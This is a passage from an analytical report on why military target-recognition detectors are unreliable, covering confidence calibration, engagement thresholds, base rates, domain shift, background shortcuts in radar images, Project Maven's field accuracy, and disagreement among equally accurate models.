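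Even the proxies may not be visible from the air. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) studied infrared images from drones flying at 60 to 130 metres, in which the median person fills a box of 12 by 19 pixels. At that size, a rifle may be thinner than a pixel. The detector reports only "person", so any judgement that the person is a combatant would have to come from another source. Replacing the background around a person also changed the detector's confidence score, although the person's own pixels stayed the same.

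### What a score of 0.62 means

The visible-light system labelled the pickup "military truck" with a score of 0.62. If the system is well calibrated, about 62 of every 100 reports with that score are correct. Testers measure the departure from this ideal by sorting reports into groups with similar scores:

calibration error = sum over groups of (reports in group ÷ all reports) × |share correct − average score|

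For example, a detector might make 100 reports with an average score of 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and another 100 with an average score of 0.6, of which 60 are correct. The first group is off by 20 percentage points and the second by none, so the calibration error, which is the average of the two gaps, is 10 points.

Detectors differ widely on such measures. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) tested 14 of them on everyday photographs, using a version of the measure that compares each score with how well the box overlaps the human-drawn one. The errors ranged from 10.6 to 34.4 points, so a score of 0.62 can mean quite different things from different detectors.

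Even the ranking of detectors by calibration can depend on the confidence threshold. In another comparison by Kuzucu and colleagues, the detector with the largest calibration error at a threshold of 0.3 had the smallest at 0.7. AP can't be used to choose the threshold, because it is highest when a detector reports every box, however unlikely.

Much of this variation is easy to remove. Developers can take labelled images that the network did not train on, compare its scores with how often it was right, and fit a curve that converts the scores into those rates. This recalibration narrowed the range for the 14 detectors to between 6.7 and 8.9 points and left their accuracy almost unchanged. It could turn the pickup's 0.62 into 0.45 without altering the network.

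Several factors affect a system's scores before any such correction. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that the class scores of Faster R-CNN, a widely used two-stage detector, were too low in the raw output and too high after the software processed its boxes further. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that calibration is generally worse near the edges of the image than in the middle, so two drones with identical software could score the same truck differently if only one has it in the centre of the frame.

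"Correct" also needs a definition. The usual one, an overlap of at least 0.5 between the detector's box and the true box, is strict for small objects. Zhang and Su give the example of a person in a box 4 pixels wide and 12 high. If the detector's box is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically, the overlap is 0.30 and the detection counts as wrong. Their alternative measure, based mainly on the distance between the box centres, gives 0.87. Among the detections that failed the overlap test with no other person nearby, 83.8 percent passed the alternative test. Two teams that recalibrate the same network under these two definitions will get different scores for the same person.

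### Choosing the threshold

The pickup appears on the operator's screen as a military truck at a threshold of 0.60, but raising the threshold to 0.70 removes it from the screen. The better setting depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

Let *p* be the probability that an object is a legitimate target, *V* the value of a right engagement and *C* the cost of a wrong one, with holding fire counted as zero. The expected value of engaging is

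*pV* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *V*)

If *C* and *V* are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong engagement is 19 times as bad as a right one is good, *C* = 19*V* and the threshold is 19 ÷ 20, or 0.95. Taken as an accurate probability, the pickup's score of 0.62 would justify an attack only if *C* were less than about 1.6 times *V*.

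The rule is a special case of a general result in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Taylor and colleagues apply the same reasoning to driving. They keep a box when *p* is at least 1 ÷ (1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed object. In the notation above, λ is *V* ÷ *C*. In one setting they discuss, λ is about 6.2, so the threshold is 0.14. A low threshold makes sense for a car, which may lose only a few seconds by slowing down for a shadow. A detector set up for driving would therefore report many objects with scores far below 0.95.

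Elkan warns that people often measure gains and losses from different baselines. Suppose a planner adds *V* for a correct engagement and also subtracts *V* for failing to engage a real target. This counts the same benefit twice and lowers the threshold for *C* = 19*V* from 0.95 to 19 ÷ 21, or about 0.90.

Even with consistent accounting, the rule needs the probability that the object is a legitimate target, whereas the system's 0.62 refers to "military truck". The rule compares only firing and holding fire, and leaves out the option of waiting for a better view. It also treats *C* as fixed, although a wrong strike next to a school may kill many more people than one on an empty road. Elkan notes that such values can vary from case to case, but a threshold set before a mission cannot reflect who is nearby.

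The formula's most serious omission is the legal principle that a target's value does not justify a low standard of proof. If *V* is four times *C*, the threshold for firing is a probability of 0.2, so up to four in five engagements could be mistakes. The formula is useful for making the trade-off explicit, but it can't show that the trade-off is acceptable. It is also unclear who should choose the numbers. Pierson finds little military doctrine on how to handle confidence scores and uncertainty.

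### When military vehicles are rare

A detector can be accurate by the usual measures even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road and 10 of them are military. A detector that finds 95 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of the civilian ones will raise about 29 alarms on average, about 20 of them false.

| | Number | Flagged as military |
|---|---|---|
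| Military vehicles | 10 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles | 990 | 19.8 |
| All vehicles | 1,000 | 29.3 |

Of the 29.3 alarms, 9.5 are correct, or about 32 percent. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, the same detector would raise 475 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 98 percent would be correct. For 95 percent of its alarms to be correct with only 10 military vehicles, the detector could flag no more than about one civilian vehicle in 2,000.

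The base rate, which is the share of vehicles that really are military, affects individual scores in the same way. Elkan proves how to correct a probability when the base rate changes from *b* to *b*′. The result is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × [*b*′ ÷ (1 − *b*′)] ÷ [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)]

If developers calibrated the detector on images in which half the vehicles were military, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that a vehicle in those images is military. On the road with 1 percent military vehicles, the same score means odds of 19 to 99, or a probability of 16 percent. The pickup's score of 0.62 means a probability of 1.6 percent. A true probability of 95 percent on this road would require an uncorrected score above 0.999.

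The correction assumes that military and civilian vehicles each look the same as before and that only the mix has changed. It also requires the new base rate, which an army may not know. If one unit assumes a base rate of 1 percent and another assumes 10 percent, the first would assign a 0.95 alarm a probability of 16 percent and the second would assign the same alarm 68 percent.

### Calibration after a change of conditions

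Weather and darkness change the images themselves, so Elkan's correction is not enough. Using clear daytime road images, Taylor and colleagues set a threshold at which their detector missed 20 percent of objects. At night, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold could restore the 20 percent miss rate, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. No threshold could recover 11 to 18 percent of the objects, because the detector never produced a matching box for them.

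The scores can also be too low. Taylor and colleagues trained a second model to convert the detector's output into probabilities, and it worked almost perfectly on new images from the same collection. But in fog images from another collection, 17 percent of the boxes to which it gave a probability of about 9 percent were real objects.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them in other conditions without further training. The table gives the calibration error of four detectors, in percentage points, and the share of their clear-weather AP that they lost at night.

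| Detector | Clear | Rain | Night | AP lost at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 58% |
| YOLO11m | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2 | 28.4 | 25.6 | 50% |
| DETR | 43.8 | 54.8 | 57.9 | 63% |

On this evidence, the two YOLO detectors' confidence scores stayed well calibrated even though the detectors lost more than half their accuracy. This is possible in principle, since a detector can find fewer objects and lower its scores to match. But the low calibration errors may be partly an artefact of the measure, which weights each group of detections by its size. Thousands of detections correctly scored near zero can hide large errors among the few confident ones, which are those an operator would act on.

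The high figures for DETR, which processes the whole image with a transformer network, should be read with similar care. It was by far the least accurate of the five even in clear weather, so it may have needed more training. Kuzucu and colleagues reduced the calibration error of a related detector from 13.8 to 2.9 points on street scenes by training it longer and on larger images. Faster R-CNN, which is off by 20 points in the table, was off by only 8.5 on Cityscapes in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. Calibration evidently depends on the particular trained network and the test images, so a buyer cannot infer it from the name of the design.

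Recalibrating a detector on the wrong images can increase its calibration error. Kuzucu and colleagues started with a detector whose error was 12.8 points. Fitting the correction on photographs from the same collection as the test images reduced the error to 1.3, but fitting it on a different public collection instead raised the error to 14.2. Some corrections still work when conditions change. One that they fitted on clear street scenes roughly halved the error in simulated fog, from 18.5 to 10.0 points on the overlap-based measure.

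A fixed correction adjusts confidence scores in the same way for familiar and unfamiliar objects. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) instead adjusts each score according to how closely the network's internal description of the object resembles those of correctly detected objects in training. The paper reports better calibration than standard methods in both familiar and changed conditions, for camera and laser-based detectors on vehicles. The method still depends on unfamiliar objects having internal descriptions that differ from those in training, which is doubtful for a civilian pickup that looks just like the military trucks in the training images.

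Most battlefield uses of image recognition do not quantify uncertainty, according to *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge* (Moore, 2023), a concept paper from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Moore proposes that troops collect and label new images in the field and use them to retrain and recalibrate their models. This requires finding out what the objects in those images really were, which may be impossible in enemy territory or after a strike has destroyed them.

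## Training data and the cues each model learns

Two companies could use the same camera, network design and class list and still sell detectors that label the same truck differently, because they trained them on different images. If one company trains on photographs of a desert in summer and the other on drone video of snowy fields, each network learns whatever cues predict "truck" in its own images.

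### Domain shift

A domain shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) list what can change between regions in aerial images: weather, street layouts, road networks, vehicle types, image resolution, lighting and camera angle. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) also reports substantial shifts between public infrared drone datasets, and even within single ones.

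In terms of probability, a data collection has two parts:

P(image, label) = P(label) × P(image | label)

When only the base rate, P(label), changes, Elkan's correction fixes the model's scores. Snow, a new camera or a different radar angle changes what a truck looks like in the image, and therefore changes P(image | label). No comparably simple correction exists for that change, because developers can't calculate in advance how a network will respond to images unlike those it was trained on.

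A detector has to both find an object and name it. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* that a domain shift can affect the two tasks differently. After a snowfall, for example, one detector may miss a truck that another finds but labels a tank.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the object. A standard example is a network that recognises ducks by the water around them. Training only lowers the average loss, and using the water as a cue lowers it just as well as using the duck's beak.

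An invented example shows why ordinary testing can miss this. A collection contains 1,000 tanks, 950 of them on mud, and 1,000 trucks, 950 of them on asphalt. Network A identifies vehicles only by the ground beneath them, while network B identifies them by shape and makes no errors. On new images from the same collection, A is right 95 percent of the time, so the two networks disagree on 5 percent of the vehicles. On another front, where half the tanks and half the trucks are on each surface, A is right only half the time and the networks disagree on half the vehicles. Real networks mix several cues, so the differences between them are less distinct.

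*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) collects many real cases, including a medical network that predicted pneumonia reasonably well without learning much about the disease. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) tested which cues networks learn from training images in which colour, shape and scale each predicted the label perfectly. The networks tended to learn simple cues, those with a short mathematical description. If this tendency holds for military images, networks trained on the same collection may well learn the same shortcut and make the same mistakes. Networks trained on different collections have different shortcuts available.

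Military images offer many incidental cues, since armies photograph the same vehicles at the same few sites. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, looked for the influence of such cues in a version of CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. It converts each image into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. The lists for photographs of dogs grouped strongly by breed, but those for 289 vehicle images cut from three public videos of the war in Ukraine did not group consistently by vehicle class. When the researchers subtracted each class's average list from the lists for its images, the results grouped largely by video. They suspect that the network's representation of a military vehicle includes some of its monotonous surroundings.

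The evidence is suggestive at best, because the three videos differ in many ways. When used as a classifier, the network correctly identified 81 percent of the vehicles in one video, 45 percent in another and 88 percent in the third. The video with the 45 percent score was low quality, which may explain the score even if the network learned no shortcut.

### Eight detector families on unseen military footage

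Few armies let outsiders test detectors on their images. STORE, a European Defence Fund project, is a partial exception. Its members recorded military vehicles in France and Norway and kept the footage private, so no public model can have trained on it. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) used this footage to test six versions of YOLO and two variants of DETR, all freely available.

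The test set has 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with boxes around 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles. The vehicles include T-62 and T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles, self-propelled howitzers, and civilian cars and vans. Snow, rain, trees and distance make many of them hard to see. The team tested each detector as downloaded, and again after retraining it on VisDrone, a public collection of drone images from Chinese cities and suburbs. No detector was trained on STORE images.

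The largest RT-DETR tested, used as downloaded, had the best overall score, 29.3 percent AP. This score uses the looser of two criteria, the usual minimum overlap of 0.5. The table gives AP at this criterion for six of the models.

| Model | Air, as downloaded | Air, retrained | Ground, as downloaded | Ground, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (L) | 15.4 | 18.5 | 22.6 | 13.1 |
| YOLO11 (X) | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |
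| YOLO-World (X) | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
| RT-DETR (R50) | 17.5 | 27.1 | 26.9 | 18.9 |
| RT-DETR (R101) | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |
| D-FINE (M) | 16.9 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 19.9 |

Retraining on drone images improved every model's score from the air and lowered it from the ground. YOLO11 rose from 13.3 to 18.8 percent on aerial views and fell from 26.7 to 10.6 percent on ground views. An army that fielded both versions would have two detectors with the same name and design, with the retrained one better for its drones and the original better for its vehicles. Rankings also depend on the view, since YOLO11 as downloaded scores higher than YOLOv5 from the ground but lower from the air.

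The test can't separate the effect of viewing angle, the obvious explanation, from that of place. All the aerial footage comes from Fontevraud in France and all the ground footage from Kongsberg in Norway, so snow, terrain and cameras changed along with the angle. The class lists may also have contributed. The detectors as downloaded had no tank class, and the team counted a report of "truck", "train" or "boat" as a vehicle. The retrained versions had learned "vehicle" only from cars, vans, trucks and buses, which perhaps made them less likely to report tracked vehicles.

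Some of the low scores arose because the annotators included a tank's gun barrel in its box and the detectors often left it out. A T-72 is roughly 7 metres long without its gun and 9.5 with it, so a side-on box around the hull alone overlaps the full box by about 0.73. That passes the looser criterion but fails at the higher thresholds of the stricter one, which averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The models had a more serious weakness in detecting small objects from the air, and none reached 10 percent on them at the stricter criterion.

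The study reports average scores but not how often the detectors disagreed, even for pairs with scores as close as YOLO11 and the smaller RT-DETR, which scored 26.7 and 26.9 percent on images taken from the ground when used as downloaded. It also merges military and civilian vehicles into one class, so a detector that reported a tank as a car was not penalized. For the pickup in the invented scene, all three labels would have counted as correct.

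The paper's text names YOLO-World as the best model for medium-sized objects, but its table lists YOLO-World at 25.4 percent and YOLOv5 at 33.8. The 33.8 could be a misprint and needs checking, because the other models, as downloaded, all score between 22.6 and 25.4 percent.

DETR models kept more of their accuracy after retraining than the YOLO models did, but this does not establish that their design copes better with new conditions in general. RT-DETR had trained on an additional 600,000 images, though D-FINE had not. Hofmeijer and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark in which the original DETR did comparatively badly on unfamiliar images. For landmine detection, *SULAND v2* (2026) finds it unclear how the detector families compare when the environment changes.

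### Radar images with the vehicle removed

Shortcuts are easier to measure in radar images, which each contain one vehicle in a known place. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) blanked out the vehicle and trained networks on the rest of each image.

The study began with the MSTAR dataset, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and then labels 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Shaya's main network, ConvNeXt, labeled 99.1 percent of the full images correctly. Shaya then set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-pixel-wide image to zero, in both training and testing, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the right vehicle in 73.3 percent of the images, compared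 with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

A model can identify a vehicle's type from the ground around it if each type stood on its own patch and the same patch appears in both training and test images. Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with warning about such shared clutter in 2004 and 2005. The collection records that might explain the effect in MSTAR are not public.

A high score without the vehicle proves that the background contains information that identifies the vehicle, but not that a network trained on full images uses it. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya recounts. When they removed the ground around the vehicles, the accuracy of a classifier trained on full MSTAR images fell from 98 to 33 percent. Hiding the vehicles instead reduced it to 27 percent. The blanked areas may have caused part of both drops, because the classifier's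 training images had none.

Shaya hid an 80-pixel square centred on each vehicle in ATRNet-STAR, and the network still identified 63.3 percent correctly, against 2.5 percent for guessing. The dataset was supposed to be less vulnerable to background cues because it was recorded at several sites. Given only the square's position and no image, the network got 5.2 percent right, so the vehicle's placement reveals little. The random split between training and test sets probably raised the 63.3 percent score, since it can put nearly identical views in both.

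This advantage became a handicap when the scene changed. When networks trained on sandstone and bare soil labelled vehicles in the city, at the factory and in woodland, accuracy on full images fell from 96.8 percent in the training scenes to 22.8 percent in the new ones. A network trained and tested on the central square alone reached 30.8 percent, so the surroundings had reduced the full-image network's accuracy, but hiding them recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost. The median vehicle fills a box of 45 by 45 pixels, about a third of the square, so even the "vehicle only" images contained a good deal of ground, shadow and layover.

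Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, whereas ConvNeXt had first trained on photographs.

| Test and input | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, full image | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| MSTAR, background only | 73.3 | 79.2 |
| ATRNet-STAR, full image | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| ATRNet-STAR, background only | 63.3 | 67.5 |
| New scenes, full image | 22.8 | 16.8 |
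| New scenes, vehicle only | 30.8 | 26.1 |
| New scenes, background only | 6.9 | 6.0 |

The two networks score almost the same on full images from familiar scenes, but SARATR-X gains 4 to 6 points more from the background in every training run. A buyer who compared only the usual scores would miss this difference. Shaya suggests, without having tested this, that SARATR-X learned terrain texture during its initial training, when it had to fill in hidden parts of radar images.

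Near-equal scores limit disagreement only under familiar conditions. On the ordinary ATRNet-STAR test, the two networks mislabel about 9.2 and 8.7 percent of the images, so they can give different labels to at most 18 percent. On the new scenes they must differ on at least 6 percent, and their average scores are consistent with differing on nearly all. The ranking is also unstable there, since SARATR-X scored higher than ConvNeXt in earlier tests by the dataset's makers.

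### Gaps in viewing angle

In earlier tests on ATRNet-STAR, accuracy fell sharply when the radar viewed vehicles from an unfamiliar downward angle, but the amount of training data varied between tests. Shaya fixed the amount at 230 images per vehicle type and trained networks on all 14 combinations of one, two or three angles from 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya then tested each network on the angles left out of its training.

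| Gap to the nearest training angle | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 57% |
| 30 degrees | 39% |
| 45 degrees | 26% |

Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. For a test at 45 degrees, training only on images from 30 degrees gave 71.0 percent, while splitting the images between 15 and 30 degrees gave 63.9 percent, because fewer images came from 30 degrees, the useful angle. The result might change with far more images at every angle.

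Much of this could appear as disagreement between otherwise identical systems. Two networks with the same design and the same number of training examples, one trained at 30 degrees and the other at 60, were tested at 45 degrees, which is 15 degrees from each training angle. The first labeled 71.0 percent of the vehicles correctly and the second 49.8 percent, so they must have given different labels to at least 21 percent of the vehicles.

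Real image libraries have uneven gaps, with some vehicles photographed from every side and others from only one. To imitate this, Shaya trained networks on images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and 10 types at only one, then tested them at the angle the 10 lacked. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network correctly labelled 9.0 percent of the images of those 10 types, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had training images at the test angle. Adding images of the other 30 types at that angle had made the 10 harder to recognise, and the network labelled 89.5 percent of their images as one of the 30. When the angles were 15 degrees apart, the effect nearly disappeared, with 68.6 percent correct instead of 71.0.

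The missing types were on the class list, so the network could have given the right answer. According to Shaya, the look of the test angle had itself become a cue for the 30 types seen at that angle. The network got 68.6 percent of the well-covered types right, so an operator could easily think it worked at this angle. The experiment involved only civilian vehicles, but if an army had photographed enemy trucks from all angles and local delivery vans from only one, the same mechanism could make a network label vans as enemy trucks.

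As a simple safeguard, Shaya proposes comparing the radar's angle, which is always known, with that of the nearest training image of each candidate type, and sending the case to an analyst if the gap is large. Shaya also warns that such errors would appear as confident identifications. That is plausible, but the experiment counted labels and did not report their confidence scores.

### What armed forces have disclosed

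In the best-known military example, from December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first worked on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25 percent of the time.

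The 90 percent figure was the program's own confidence, not a measured success rate. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 65 percentage points, a calibration error that might have let most of its mistakes pass a threshold of 0.80. Simpson blamed the training data. The anecdote fits Shaya's findings on angle, but the sensor and the number of missiles also changed, and Simpson gave no sample size.

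Later disclosures mostly concern Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by searching drone video for objects. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about it, told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, puts their earlier accuracy in Afghanistan at 70 percent. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed on snow and on tanks with their turrets blown off, and detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent. Scores recovered after the Americans collected satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had the vendors retrain their models. This took time during the opening phase of the war, when the targeting cell most needed the algorithms.

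Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent overall and below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts scored 84 percent. None of these accounts explains exactly what counted as accurate, so the percentages cannot be compared with one another or with AP. They may also be out of date. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports dramatic improvement in the wider targeting platform since 2023–2024 but gives no new detection figure. Progress seems slower on board drones. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the autonomous drones the United States is developing, partly because the software is hard to fit to many different aircraft.

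An unreliable detector can still find people whom observers miss. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. During one live raid, however, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed.

### Widening the training data

The direct remedy is to train on images of the place where the system will operate, which Liezenga and colleagues conclude remains crucial for military recognition. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence, for example, will train drone software on 500,000 hours of video from the war. Such footage helps most with the vehicles, seasons and cameras it contains.

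When real images are scarce, developers vary the ones they have. One technique, mosaic, joins pieces of several training images into a new one, which weakens the link between an object and its usual background. Other techniques generate artificial scenes or edit photographs. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) adds synthetic camouflage to images of 15 types of military vehicle. Fang and colleagues adapt a detector to a new region with weak supervision, meaning labels less complete than a full set of bounding boxes, and report AP gains of 4 to 23 percent over training on the original region alone.

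Several studies that Hofmeijer and colleagues review found that variety in artificial training images matters more than realism. Adding even a few real photographs often improves detection much further. Nobody is sure why, but detectors may learn to rely on flaws in the artificial images, such as a rendering error that appears only on one type of vehicle, and real photographs may weaken that association. Two developers who fill the same gap in their training data with different image generators could therefore introduce different flaws. Their detectors could then disagree about a real truck for reasons that neither developer would find by testing on its own artificial images.

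## Disagreement and shared error among equally accurate models

Two detectors can disagree even if they share the same training images, labels, class list and network design. Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the images in random order, so a second run produces a different network. That network may be as accurate as the first but mislabel different vehicles.

### Why the training data do not settle the model

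An invented classifier with only two weights shows how this happens. It records whether a vehicle is long (+1) or short (−1) and hot (+1) or cool (−1), and calculates

score = *a* × length + *b* × heat

A positive score means "military" and a negative one "civilian". In the training data, every military vehicle is long and hot and every civilian one is short and cool, so any weights with a positive sum label all of them correctly. But a long, cool vehicle scores +1 (military) if *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, and −1 (civilian) if *a* is 1 and *b* is 2. Testing these two classifiers on images that resemble the training data would not reveal this difference.

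The random starting values of *a* and *b* decide which of them the developers get. Length and heat always have the same value in the training data, so every training step changes *a* and *b* by the same amount and leaves *a* − *b* unchanged. That difference is the score of a long, cool vehicle, such as an army truck that has stood all night with its engine off.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. It means that more than one model can fit the data and meet the accuracy target. Adding some long, cool vehicles to the training data would solve the problem in the example, but real networks have millions of weights, and no dataset covers every combination of features.

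### Ambiguity and discrepancy

The result is predictive multiplicity, the existence of equally accurate models that give conflicting labels to individual cases. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two ways to measure it. They take the most accurate model as a baseline and count as competitors all models whose error rate is at most slightly higher, for example by one percentage point. Then

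discrepancy = the largest share of labels that could change if a single competitor replaced the baseline

ambiguity = the share of cases that at least one competitor labels differently from the baseline

Their smallest example has 100 cases with two yes-or-no features. The table recasts it with vehicles, 25 in each row.

| Features present | True label | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
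| Neither | civilian | civilian | civilian | civilian | military |
| Only the second | military | military | military | civilian | military |
| Only the first | military | military | civilian | military | military |
| Both | civilian | military | civilian | civilian | civilian |

Each model is right about 75 vehicles, and no model that simply adds up weighted features can do better. Replacing one model with any other changes 50 labels, so the discrepancy is 50 percent. The ambiguity is 100 percent, because each vehicle's label changes under at least one competing model.

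Greater accuracy limits such conflicts. Marx and colleagues prove that the discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance. With an error rate of 10 percent and a tolerance of one point, a replacement could change at most 21 percent of the labels.

The researchers also applied the measures to data on whether American defendants reoffend. Switching to a model only 1 percent less accurate could change the predictions for more than 17 percent of the people, and 44 percent had a prediction that depended on the choice of model. These are worst cases for simple linear models, since they searched for the competing models that disagreed most. Two models from ordinary training runs would normally disagree less.

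Models can also agree on every label and still conflict in their scores. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, describe two models that make identical yes-or-no predictions on an artificial dataset, but one gives a certain case a risk of 9.3 percent and the other 40 percent. A system with a threshold of 0.30 would act on the second score but not the first. In their experiments, conflicts were most common for cases that were unlike the rest of the data and close to the boundary between the classes. The pickup full of pipes fits that description fairly well, with its unusual load and its score of 0.62. However, the models they tested were simpler than the networks in a detector.

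### Fifty versions of one medical classifier

The most direct measurements for deep networks come from medicine. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) paired each of five sets of medical images with each of four network designs and trained 50 networks for each pairing. Those 50 networks differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. Their other layers started with the same weights, learned from everyday photographs.

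An image counted as unstable if the 50 networks did not all give it the same label. The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2 percent for blood cells with the ConvNeXt design to 50 percent for breast ultrasound with EfficientNetB2.

The 50 percent counts every image on which at least one of the 50 networks disagreed with the others. A typical pair disagrees on far fewer images, at most about 23 percent, because the networks were right 88.5 percent of the time on average. The ultrasound set was also tiny, with 546 images for training and 156 for testing. But the 50 networks are only a sample of all the equally good ones, and a larger sample could reveal more unstable images.

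It is hard to tell which of the 50 networks is best. In one ultrasound group, accuracy varied by up to 16 points, but much of that could be chance because there were so few test images. In a conservative statistical test, only two of the 1,000 networks were significantly worse than the best in their group. Networks that did well on one set of held-out images often did worse on another.

A second test, which compares two networks image by image, distinguished far more networks from each other. Among the ConvNeXt networks for abdominal CT scans, it distinguished the best from 88 percent of the others. Networks may therefore seem equally accurate only because the test was too weak to find a difference. An army that chooses between versions of a detector after a short field trial faces the same problem.

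Larger networks increased the share of stable images when they were also more accurate. On OCT scans, which show the layers of the retina, moving from a small EfficientNet to a larger one raised average accuracy from 86.7 to 91.1 percent and the share of stable images by about 10 percentage points. On chest X-rays, accuracy hardly changed, but the level of agreement among the 50 networks changed for 13 percent of the images. An upgrade can therefore change which cases are uncertain even when average accuracy stays about the same.

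The same mechanism applies to targeting, because developers of military detectors can also start from a public network and train it further, as Liezenga and colleagues did with drone images. The medical percentages don't apply, however, because the tasks and test conditions differ. The medical networks only had to label an image, whereas a detector must also find the object, which gives two versions another way to differ. The medical test images also came from the same collections as the training images, while a battlefield brings new terrain, weather and camouflage. Both would probably increase the unstable share. Video might reduce it, since a detector sees the same truck in many frames. A reliable figure would require training dozens of versions of a military detector and comparing their labels vehicle by vehicle.

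### What two 90 percent scores allow

If two classifiers label the same vehicles as either "military" or "civilian", and each classifies about 90 percent of them correctly, they can disagree on between 0 and about 20 percent of the vehicles, depending on how many errors they share. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 18 percent.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use a measure called error consistency, written κ (kappa), to compare such overlap with chance:

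κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c*ₒ is the observed share of cases in which both systems are right or both are wrong, and *c*ₑ is the share expected if their errors were independent. For the two classifiers, *c*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If they disagree on 10 percent of the vehicles, *c*ₒ is 0.90 and κ is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. A κ of 0 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means the two systems fail on exactly the same cases.

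| Both wrong | Disagreement rate | κ | Share of agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −0.11 | 0% |
| 1% (independent errors) | 18% | 0 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.44 | 5.6% |
| 7% | 6% | 0.67 | 7.4% |
| 10% | 0% | 1 | 10% |

The last column matters most to anyone who uses a second system to confirm the first. If their errors are independent, agreement lowers the chance of a wrong label from 10 percent to 1.2 percent. At a κ of 0.67, agreement lowers that chance only to 7.4 percent, even though the two systems agree far more often and so look more reassuring.

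With more than two classes, testers need both κ and the disagreement rate, because κ depends only on whether each label is right. If one system calls a tank a truck and the other calls it a bus, the case counts as consistent under κ but as a conflict in the disagreement rate.

### Estimating the error rate from disagreement

The disagreement rate between two retrained networks is often close to their error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found this in networks of the same design trained on the same images. In one test, they trained 100 networks on 10,000 small photographs in ten classes and varied only the random start. The average error rate was 33.7 percent and the average disagreement rate was 30.7 percent. When the networks were trained on different images instead, the error rate was 34.1 percent and the disagreement rate was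 35.4 percent.

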